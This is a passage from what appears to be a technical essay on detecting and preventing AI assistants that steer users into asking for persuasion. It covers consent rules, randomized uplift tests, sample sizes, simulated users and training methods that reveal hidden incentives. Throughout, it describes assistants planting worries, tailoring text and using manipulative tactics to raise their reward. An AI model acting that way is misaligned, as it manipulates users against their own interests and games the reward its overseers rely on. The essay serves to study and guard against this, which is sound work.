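5. Otherwise, treat the request as prompted and give ordinary help.

The smoker's request passes at step 4. The man's request is harder to judge, because he was the first to write that he ought to leave and may never mention recruiters. The reviewer has to notice that a remark two messages earlier gave the man a reason to worry about staying. A language model could look for such links, but it will miss some and report others that don't exist.

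The user loses less than it may seem when the assistant treats a request as prompted. If the assistant warns him that his passport is about to expire, and he replies "talk me into renewing it today", the rule forbids only the persuasion. The assistant can still tell him how long a renewal takes and help with the form. The warning itself is also allowed if it is honest information. Similarly, the FDA wants companies to mention a relevant risk even when the question did not cover it. However, users who really wanted to be persuaded do lose something, including the 10 in every 60 who would have asked for persuasion even after a neutral opening.

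ESMA's standard of knowledge suggests a further safeguard. If a developer learns from its logs that a certain remark by the assistant often precedes requests, it can list that remark as a prompt from then on, even if no one can explain why the remark works. When it is unclear from the record whether the user or the assistant started, the cautious choice is to treat the request as prompted. Ecovis similarly describes the burden of proof as lying with the crypto firm.

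### How far a request reaches and when it lapses

A user who asks for reasons to leave his job hasn't asked to be persuaded to drop his pension plan. Existing rules limit both what a request covers and how long it lasts, though in different ways.

| Rule | What a request covers | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| US draft on off-label questions | The specific question | Once the company has answered it |
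| EU guidelines on crypto firms | Products of the same category and similar risk | After the original transaction |
| Coding rule for motivational interviewing | The current topic and manner of advice | After several minutes, or on a change of topic or manner |

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change, such as to stop drinking. Researchers who rate counsellors distinguish persuading with permission from persuading without it. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) uses a version of this coding rule in which general permission may last for several minutes, but the counsellor has to ask again before changing the topic, becoming more directive, taking the role of expert or prescribing a plan.

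This limit on manner would be useful for an assistant. If the man asks for the case for leaving, the assistant may argue for leaving, but it may not draft his resignation letter and urge him to send it tonight unless he asks for that too. The assistant would also gain less from inducing a request, because one request would no longer permit persuasion on everything that follows.

The coding rule allows the counsellor to get permission during or even after the persuasion, as long as the two are close together. Copying this part of the rule would be dangerous because an assistant could then seek approval from a user whose mind it had already changed.

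How long a request should last depends on the kind of help requested. ESMA declined to set a fixed period but gave an example: a client who asks to buy a crypto-asset has not invited the firm to market more of it to him a month later. In its consultation paper, ESMA had suggested that even a couple of weeks would be too long. In the annex to the guidelines, it also objects to a notification, sent two days after a purchase, that encourages the client to look at trending assets of other types. But if the requested service needs a continuing relationship, the firm may maintain that relationship without a time limit.

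A request to an assistant could lapse when the subject changes or the session ends, unless the user has asked for something longer. If the smoker asks for a push every morning for a month, the assistant should provide it. A standing setting needs an end date too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends renewing consent periodically, because people tend to accept later drawbacks for convenience now. A renewal question is an offer, so a program should ask it in fixed words instead of the assistant, and the setting should lapse if the user doesn't answer.

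### Clicks, wording and separate channels

Clicking an "I agree" box is weak evidence of consent, because a firm can write any statement beside the button and clients will press it to get to what they came for. An assistant could ask the man to confirm that the idea of resigning was his own. His answer would be a useful record of what he believed at that moment, but the assistant should still check the conversation, since his confirmation can't change how the request arose.

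A stricter design ignores clicks and a simple "yes", and requires the user to write in his own words what he wants to be persuaded of. This rules out suggested questions and most offers. It also narrows the request, because he has to name a subject. The requirement is harder to meet for people who find writing difficult or are using a second language. It also would not have stopped the man with the CV, because he wrote his plea himself.

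Another design is based on the separation of medical staff from sales staff. The main assistant never persuades anyone. When a user asks for persuasion, it passes the request to a second model, and the developer trains the main assistant without any reward for what happens after the handover. In the causal diagram, the main assistant's first reply can still affect the request, but the request no longer affects the main assistant's reward. The incentive to induce requests returns if the developer rates the whole conversation, or chooses between versions of the main assistant by how many users they hand over.

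Separation has practical drawbacks. The second model needs some of the earlier conversation to be useful. If it receives the whole conversation, it may build on a worry that the main assistant planted. If it receives only the request, the smoker has to explain herself again.

Some duties should apply whatever a person has agreed to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls these structural backstops and values them most because they still protect people when every attempt to improve consent fails. For an assistant, one such backstop would be a ban on false claims and flattery during requested persuasion. It would limit the harm from induced requests that every check had missed.

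### Users who do not know to ask

The main objection to this approach is that silence also shapes choices. A smoker who doesn't know that an assistant can help her quit won't ask, so an assistant that waits for her to ask has in effect decided that she won't get help. The rule favours people who are confident, well informed and used to asking for things. The clearest evidence comes from Victoria, where some patients missed a legal option because nobody was allowed to mention it.

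Unrequested suggestions can help in less serious matters too. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) studied a writing tool that made suggestions unasked. Its users came across ideas they would not have thought to request. The researchers had expected them to feel less ownership of their text, but they did not. The paper hypothesizes that people find it easier to reject a suggestion when they made no effort to get it. But reactions varied. One participant liked the tool's help with phrasing, yet felt that "my territory was invaded" when it proposed themes.

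The comparison with Victoria overstates the objection in one respect. The ban there kept information from patients, whereas a request rule restricts only attempts to change a user's mind. An assistant may tell anyone who asks about smoking that treatments exist and where to find them. The uninformed user misses only the persuasion and the knowledge that it is available.

A fixed notice can supply that knowledge. Before the conversation starts, the interface could show every user the same sentences:

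"This assistant gives information and help. It will try to change your mind only if you ask it to, on a subject you choose. You can stop it at any time."

A program displays the notice, so the assistant can't decide who sees it, when they see it or how it is worded. The diagram has an arrow from the notice to the request, but none from the assistant's replies to the notice. If the notice raises the share of users who ask after a neutral opening from 10% to 25%, the assistant's expected reward rises from 2.8 to 4, but the assistant can't make the notice appear. A request that follows the notice can therefore count as user-initiated. The notice does not remove the incentive to plant worries, so the check on prompting is still needed.

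The wording needs the same protection. A company that tries twenty versions and keeps the one that produces the most requests has moved the decision from the assistant to itself. It should choose the version that people understand best, and settle on it before looking at how many of them ask. The text should also not mention a particular subject, since "Ask me to help you find a better job" would be a loaded offer to every user.

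People stop reading a notice that is always the same. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends disclosure at the moment when it matters, and a smoker is more likely to take in the notice when she is asking about cigarettes than when she first opens an account. But if the notice depends on the conversation, the assistant can trigger it, for example by asking her whether she smokes. As a compromise, a separate program could read only the user's opening message and, if its subject is on a published list, show a fixed text for that subject before the assistant replies.

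Victoria's amendment resembles this compromise, since it allows the subject to come up only in a relevant discussion and together with the alternatives. A fixed text about smoking could similarly mention the assistant's help, a doctor and a telephone quitline, and add that the user may just want an answer to her question. Some people still won't ask, because they are shy or don't realise that the notice applies to them. A designer who thinks that loss is too great for a certain subject has a reason to accept neutral offers there, and to have a program write them.

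### Influence without a visible prompt

An assistant can lead someone towards a request without making the remarks, offers or hints that a check for prompting looks for. For instance, it can polish the parts of a man's CV that suit a new employer and leave the rest dull. After reading a description of himself as ready for new challenges, he may ask the assistant to urge him to change jobs, and the transcript will show him raising the subject first. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites findings that an opinionated writing assistant changes both the views people express in their text and the attitudes they hold afterwards. It also cites research in which users mistook some manipulative behaviour by chatbots for ordinary assistance.

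Asking users whether they felt steered would not fill this gap. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that AI advice adapted to a person's style or circumstances could gain influence without offering new evidence, and that recognising the personalisation did not seem to help people resist it. People whose advice was adapted to their circumstances reported feeling more influenced, but the study found no matching drop in their ratings of the AI. High ratings are therefore not evidence that a request was the user's own idea.

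A developer can reduce this kind of influence by giving the assistant less information about the user to adapt to, for instance by keeping notes on a user's worries out of conversations about other things, though this also makes its help less personal. Without such limits, reviewers could detect the influence only by comparing groups of users, because no single transcript contains anything objectionable.

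### Influence from earlier sessions

If the assistant makes its remark on Monday and the man asks for persuasion on Thursday, a program that reads only Thursday's conversation will classify the request as unprompted. The drug draft sets no time limit on prompting, so a doctor's question counts as solicited no matter how long after the sales visit the doctor asks it. ESMA expects firms to keep records of their whole relationship with a client. An assistant could likewise search its earlier sessions with the user before accepting a request.

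The developer then has to decide how far back to search. With no limit, one careless remark about careers would permanently bar the man from getting help with a decision he may have thought through for months. If the limit were a week, training that rewards the assistant across sessions would favor remarks that take more than a week to work. A reasonable compromise would be a longer limit for subjects where persuasion could do more damage, such as resigning, though no evidence shows how long the effect of such a remark lasts.

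Searching also requires the developer to keep the records, which some users will not want. A search finds nothing if the man deleted Monday's session or used another account. He may also have read the remark in a different product from the same company. ESMA addresses a similar problem by counting solicitation by anyone with close links to the firm, but a developer can trace such links only where its products share data about users.

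Standing settings have the same problem, although they rank highest within a single conversation. If the man switches on "challenge my career choices" on Tuesday because of the assistant's remark on Monday, every later attempt to persuade him will rest on a choice that the assistant helped to produce. Asking users to choose the setting when they first open an account avoids this, but they must then choose before they have experienced the assistant's persuasion.

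## Measuring induced requests before and after release

A transcript rarely shows whether a request was induced. To be sure about the man with the CV, a reviewer would need to know what he would have written after a different opening reply, and nobody can run his conversation twice. A developer can, however, measure request uplift by comparing the assistant's users with similar users of a neutral one:

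request uplift = share who ask (tested assistant) − share who ask (neutral assistant)

If the developer assigns users at random, the two groups differ only by chance in what their members wanted beforehand. A difference in their requests that is too large to be due to chance must then come from the assistants.

### The test procedure

1. Record what each user wants before the conversation.
2. Assign the user at random to the tested assistant or the neutral one, without revealing which.
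3. Let the user work on a task of his own and stop when he likes.
4. Count the users in each group who ask for influence at least once.
5. Subtract one share from the other and calculate the margin of error.

The record from step 1 shows whether the people who ask already wanted the help, and whether certain kinds of user account for most of the uplift. But the questions can prompt requests. Asking the man whether he would like to be talked into resigning would suggest the idea to both groups and might hide the uplift. It is safer to ask what he hopes to get done, then have him rate his views on several subjects, most of them irrelevant. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues similarly began their study of AI advice with distractor questions (*The Hidden Puppet Master*, 2026). The developer can also skip the questions for a random half of each group and check whether the request rate changes.

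Step 3 sets no minimum conversation length, because people who must keep talking may ask for persuasion just to fill the time. Step 4 records only whether a user asks for persuasion at all, because later requests depend on how well the assistant handled the first.

### Choosing the neutral assistant

The neutral assistant should differ from the tested one only in ways that might induce requests. It needs the same interface and general ability, and it must grant requests for persuasion. A good candidate is a version of the tested model from before any training on requested persuasion, with instructions to do only what the user asks.

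When the tested assistant is compared with a neutral one that adds nothing, the uplift includes requests that follow from honest warnings. A second neutral assistant, instructed to mention problems the user needs to know about, can help estimate how many. Suppose 7% of users ask with the tested assistant, 4% with the one that adds nothing and 6% with the one that gives warnings. Honest warnings could then explain two of the three percentage points of uplift. The developer should keep both neutral assistants unchanged as standards for later releases.

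### Labelling requests

For each request, a labeller records what the user asked for (a check, a set of reasons or active persuasion), the subject, and how much the assistant had prompted the request. The main count should include only explicit requests for persuasion. Hints such as "I suppose I really should leave" need a separate count, because an assistant may learn to treat them as permission. Labellers should first read only the user's messages, so they can't recognise the assistant by its style.

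A language model can do much of this work, but it is least reliable on borderline cases. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used one to detect manipulative tactics in replies. The model was right on 94.8% of clear examples, but on only 57.3% of a set of mostly difficult ones. People also disagreed about the difficult cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, agreement was 0.15 between experts and the model, and −0.046 between experts and lay raters.

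Labelling errors make an increase in requests harder to detect. Suppose the true request rate rises from 4% to 7%, and the labeller catches 90% of real requests but also marks 3% of the other conversations as requests. The measured rates are then about 6.5% and 9.1%, so the gap shrinks to 2.6 points and the test needs 1,650 conversations in each group instead of 900.

### How many conversations the test needs

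The figure of 900 comes from a standard formula for comparing two shares, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of conversations in each group, with one conversation per user. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning that two identical assistants would produce a false alarm in 5% of tests. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 4% to 7%:

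n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0651) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 900

Smaller effects need far more conversations:

| Rise in the share who ask | Conversations in each group |
|---|---|
| 4% to 7% | 900 |
| 4% to 6% | 1,860 |
| 4% to 5% | 6,700 |

The lower rows matter if an assistant steers only a susceptible 2% of users, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues learned to do.

If 900 people talk to each assistant and the request rates are 4% for the neutral assistant and 7% for the tested one, they make 36 and 63 requests. The uplift is three points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 5.1. About 27 of the 63 requests would not have happened with the neutral assistant, but the developer can't tell which. The true figure could be higher, because the tested assistant may have discouraged some people who would otherwise have asked. So even with a clear uplift, the developer knows only that any one of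 the 63 requests had at least a 43% chance (27 ÷ 63) of not happening with the neutral assistant.

### A harmless cause of the same rise

Suppose the tested assistant ends some replies by mentioning that it can argue for a change if the user wants. Smokers who have long wanted someone to persuade them to quit learn that they can ask for this, and the share who ask rises from 4% to 7%. An assistant that gives users new worries could produce the same figures.

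To separate the two causes, the developer can repeat the test and show both groups a neutral notice, before the conversation, that persuasion is available on request. In this invented example, the notice alone raises requests by three points among people who didn't know:

| Cause of the extra requests | Neutral and tested, no notice | Neutral and tested, with notice |
|---|---|---|
| Users learn that help exists | 4% and 7% | 7% and 7% |
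| The assistant plants worries | 4% and 7% | 7% and 10% |

If users only lacked information, the gap closes because the notice gives that information to everyone, but if the assistant plants worries, the gap remains. Detecting a difference between 7% and 10% takes about 1,350 conversations in each group. Showing that the gap has shrunk takes more, about 2,000 in each of the four groups, because every group adds random error.

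Another follow-up is to wait a day and have a program, not the assistant, ask everyone who requested persuasion whether they still want it. The assistant has to hold off on persuading them until they answer, since users it has already persuaded will probably say yes. Suppose 30 of the 36 people in the neutral group still want it. If the extra requests in the tested group came from people whose wish was equally settled, about 52 of the 63 should still want it too. If only 33 do, most of the extra requests reflected a passing wish.

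The next-day question misses worries that last. The man with the CV may lie awake over the remark about long stays and want persuasion even more in the morning. The notice would catch that case, so the question works best alongside it. Neither measure shows whether a remark was a planted worry or an honest warning, so the second neutral assistant is useful.

### Separating the effect from the incentive

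An uplift shows that the assistant's replies lead to requests, but a useful remark can have this side effect even if training didn't reward replies for leading to requests. To test whether the reward is responsible, the developer can train a second copy from the same starting point, with the same data and settings but without the reward for requested influence. Both copies then answer the same opening messages, and reviewers who don't know which copy wrote each reply count the offers and leading remarks. If the copy trained with the reward makes more of them, the reward is the likely cause.

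The developer can then measure with real users how much of the uplift depends on the reward. If 4% ask with the neutral assistant, 5% with the retrained copy and 7% with the original, removing the reward eliminates two of the three points of uplift, and the remaining point is a side effect. Training runs vary by chance, so the developer needs several with the reward and several without it. Removing the whole reward may also make the copy less persuasive and change its general style. A cleaner comparison keeps the reward for the persuasive reply itself but doesn't apply it to earlier replies.

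If retraining is too expensive, the developer can change the assistant's instructions. Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *CogManip* with two models in simulated conversations, scoring manipulative tactics from 0 to 10. DeepSeek-V3.2's score for encouraging dependency rose by 0.70 when it was instructed to pursue an outcome, such as steering the user towards one option, and fell by 1.41 when it was instructed to respect the user's autonomy. The same changes had almost no effect on how well simulated users resisted GPT-5.4.

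Such a test shows how a model responds to a stated goal, but a model may also act on an incentive it learned in training when no goal is stated. Instructions in the system prompt can also cause the problem, as they may have with ChatGPT's teasers, so the developer should run both the retrained copy and the original with the same system prompt, then run both without one.

### A unit test for hidden incentives

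Before training a full assistant, a developer can check whether the training method ignores later rewards as intended. The check can be modelled on two small tests that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough ability and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. They worried that a harmless-looking change to the training method could reveal a hidden incentive.

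In their reinforcement learning test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next by 1, much as a leading opening lowers the first reply's score and raises the second's. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0 so that training should count only the current reward. The agent passes if it defects and fails if it mostly cooperates, because cooperation means that future rewards affected what it learned.

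Agents trained with a basic learning algorithm passed the test, but they often failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, the method from the recommender simulation that replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made failure more likely. The basic algorithm still looked only one step ahead, but the selection favoured learners that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation. A developer makes a similar selection by training each reply separately and then releasing the version of the assistant that users rate highest.

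Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs even without any such selection, with the agent cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that tends to repeat its actions usually cooperates right after it has cooperated, when rewards are high, so Q-learning overestimates the value of cooperating. The same error could occur when training an assistant with memory. If the assistant habitually makes leading remarks, many of its sessions will start with a user already primed to ask by an earlier remark. Those sessions score well, and training may credit the high scores to the remarks made in them.

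Krueger and colleagues propose moving the learners between environments as a remedy. This reduced failures in the unit tests to nearly the level of the basic algorithm, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with ten learners and very frequent replacement. The same remedy did not work well in the recommender simulation, so a fix that passes a small test still needs testing in a larger setting.

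A test of a request rule could use the neutral and leading openings from the running example. The developer trains a small model with the exact method planned for the assistant, including any later choice between versions. If the method is meant to give openings no credit for requests, the model should learn the neutral opening. The developer should also train the model the ordinary way, counting later rewards in full, and confirm that it learns the leading opening. Without this check, a model too weak to learn anything would pass the test.

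If a small model passes the test, that doesn't guarantee a larger one will. In the simulated recommender, population-based training changed users more than basic training did, but only when the learners were more than 60% accurate. At lower accuracy, it changed users less than basic training did.

### What existing evaluations measure

The study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind is the closest existing template for a test with real users. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investment and health. Each participant rated a belief from 0 to 100, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read cards that argued for one side. Both versions of the model had a hidden goal, but only one had instructions to use manipulative tactics. Afterwards, participants rated the belief again and could act on it,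 for instance by investing part of their bonus.

In the investment experiments, some participants initially favoured the fund that the model or the cards argued against. Of these, 65% switched after talking to the model with manipulative instructions, 62% after talking to the model without them, and 35% after reading the cards. The two versions of the model had similar effects, even though one used manipulative tactics far more often. In the policy experiments, where the researchers counted tactics, 30.3% of replies from the version with manipulative instructions contained one, compared with 8.8% from the version without. Counting suspicious phrases is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what users do. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer should measure uplift separately in different countries.

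A test of induced requests could reuse the random assignment, the ratings beforehand and the real choices afterwards. The cards could not serve as the neutral assistant, because nobody can ask a card for persuasion. The closest measure of requests is the number of people who accepted an offer to discuss their investments with a human adviser. That was 225 of 1,144 (19.7%) after manipulative instructions and 173 of 1,020 (17.0%) after the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. By the formula above, reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about 3,200 people in each group.

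Shen and colleagues come closer to providing a suitable neutral assistant. Their 1,035 participants each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o, now an old model, for five to ten turns. In four of the six conditions, the assistant had a hidden goal, either harmful or beneficial, and used manipulative tactics. In the other two, it had no hidden goal, and in one of these it adapted its answers to the user's profile. A developer could use these two versions as neutral assistants to separate the effect of personal details from the effect of steering.

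Beliefs moved by an average of about 16 points out of 100, in one direction or the other. The study also tested nine measures from earlier work on detecting manipulation, and eight had no clear relation to how far beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137. Participants gave their final ratings right after the conversation, so the study doesn't show whether the changes lasted until the next day.

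*CogManip* covers the widest range of models and situations, but it uses GPT-4o in place of real users. Yue and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios, including career decisions and purchases, and ran each with 13 models for four turns. GPT-4o also scored the replies for 15 manipulative tactics. The scenarios and tactic scores could help a developer look for steering in the turns before a request. In these conversations, attempts to redefine the user's problem tended to appear early and emotional pressure late.

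None of the three studies counts requests for influence. In *CogManip*, a script supplies the user's opening request. In the two human studies, the assistants with hidden goals could try to influence users without being asked.

### How far to trust simulated users

Simulated users are cheap to run, and a developer can expose them to risks that it would be unethical to impose on real people. The developer can also run the same simulated user many times after each opening, which allows the comparison that was impossible for the man with the CV.

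The rates measured with simulated users are much less trustworthy. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic rose from 30.3% to 64.5% with manipulative instructions, and from 8.8% to 22.3% without them. They attribute this to differences in how real and simulated people interact, so an unrealistic user can distort the assistant's behaviour as well as the user's response to it.

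Language models are also poor at predicting how people will react. Shen and colleagues gave four models the full conversation and the participant's initial belief, and asked them to predict the final belief. Predicted and actual changes had a correlation between 0.38 and 0.46, and the typical error was at least 20 points. GPT-4o predicted slightly too little change, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 predicted too much. Adding the person's age, income and personality scores hardly helped. A model that wrongly predicts how far a remark will move someone will probably also wrongly predict whether it will lead them to ask for influence, although predicting a belief is a different task from simulating a user.

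Simulated users are therefore best for finding suspicious openings and comparing versions, while real users are needed to confirm the size of the effect. A developer can check the simulator by testing a few known openings on both simulated and real users. If real requests rise from 4% to 7% and simulated ones from 30% to 70%, the simulator may still rank openings correctly, but the size of its increase is a poor estimate of the effect on real users. Using different models as the simulated user and the judge also reduces the risk that both miss the same kind of steering.

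### Monitoring after release

After release, the developer can keep a small random share of users on the neutral assistant. Comparing this month's requests with last month's is not enough, because more smokers want to quit in January whatever the assistant writes. If 1% of users stay on the neutral assistant, the request rate for everyone else is known almost exactly, and by the same formula about 340 neutral conversations would be enough to detect a difference between 4% and 7%. But only about 14 of those conversations would include a request, so waiting for 1,000 neutral conversations would be more reliable.

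To calculate the uplift and investigate its cause, the developer needs to log:

- the version of the model, its system prompt and any notice the user saw;
- the user's random group and any earlier sessions on the same subject;
- the first request, its labels and every reply before it;
- what the assistant did next, and whether the user later withdrew the request or regretted it;
- the score each reply received, if the conversation goes into training.

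These logs contain people's worries about their health and work. After labelling the transcripts, the developer can delete most of them, keeping only the labels and a small sample to check the labels against. The sample should be stored with users' consent.

An average can hide a large uplift on one subject, so the developer should also calculate the uplift separately for subjects such as work, health and money. Testing 20 subjects at 5% significance would produce one false alarm on average if nothing were wrong. Dividing the significance threshold by 20 prevents most of these, but raises the number of conversations needed from 900 to about 1,700 in each group for each subject. Checking every week also produces more false alarms, so the developer should fix the dates in advance.

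The developer should decide before release which results will lead to a change, because afterwards they will be tempted to explain away an uplift. The one-point limit in this table is only an example, and a subject such as resigning from a job may need a lower one.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The whole confidence interval for the uplift is above one point | Accept only user-initiated requests on that subject while investigating |
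| The gap closes when both groups see the notice | Keep the notice and remove the assistant's own offers |
| Leading openings become rarer without the reward | Retrain with the request held fixed, or with no later reward reaching earlier replies |
| Openings stay the same without the reward, but the uplift remains | Leave the reward alone and block or reword the remarks that lead to requests |
| Users ask clearly less often than with the neutral assistant | Check for a penalty on requests, such as too large a deduction |

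An uplift whose interval runs from −1 to 4 points should not count as a pass, because the true effect could be zero or serious. The developer should keep collecting conversations until the interval lies entirely above or below the limit. In the meantime, it should accept requests on high-risk subjects only if users initiated them.
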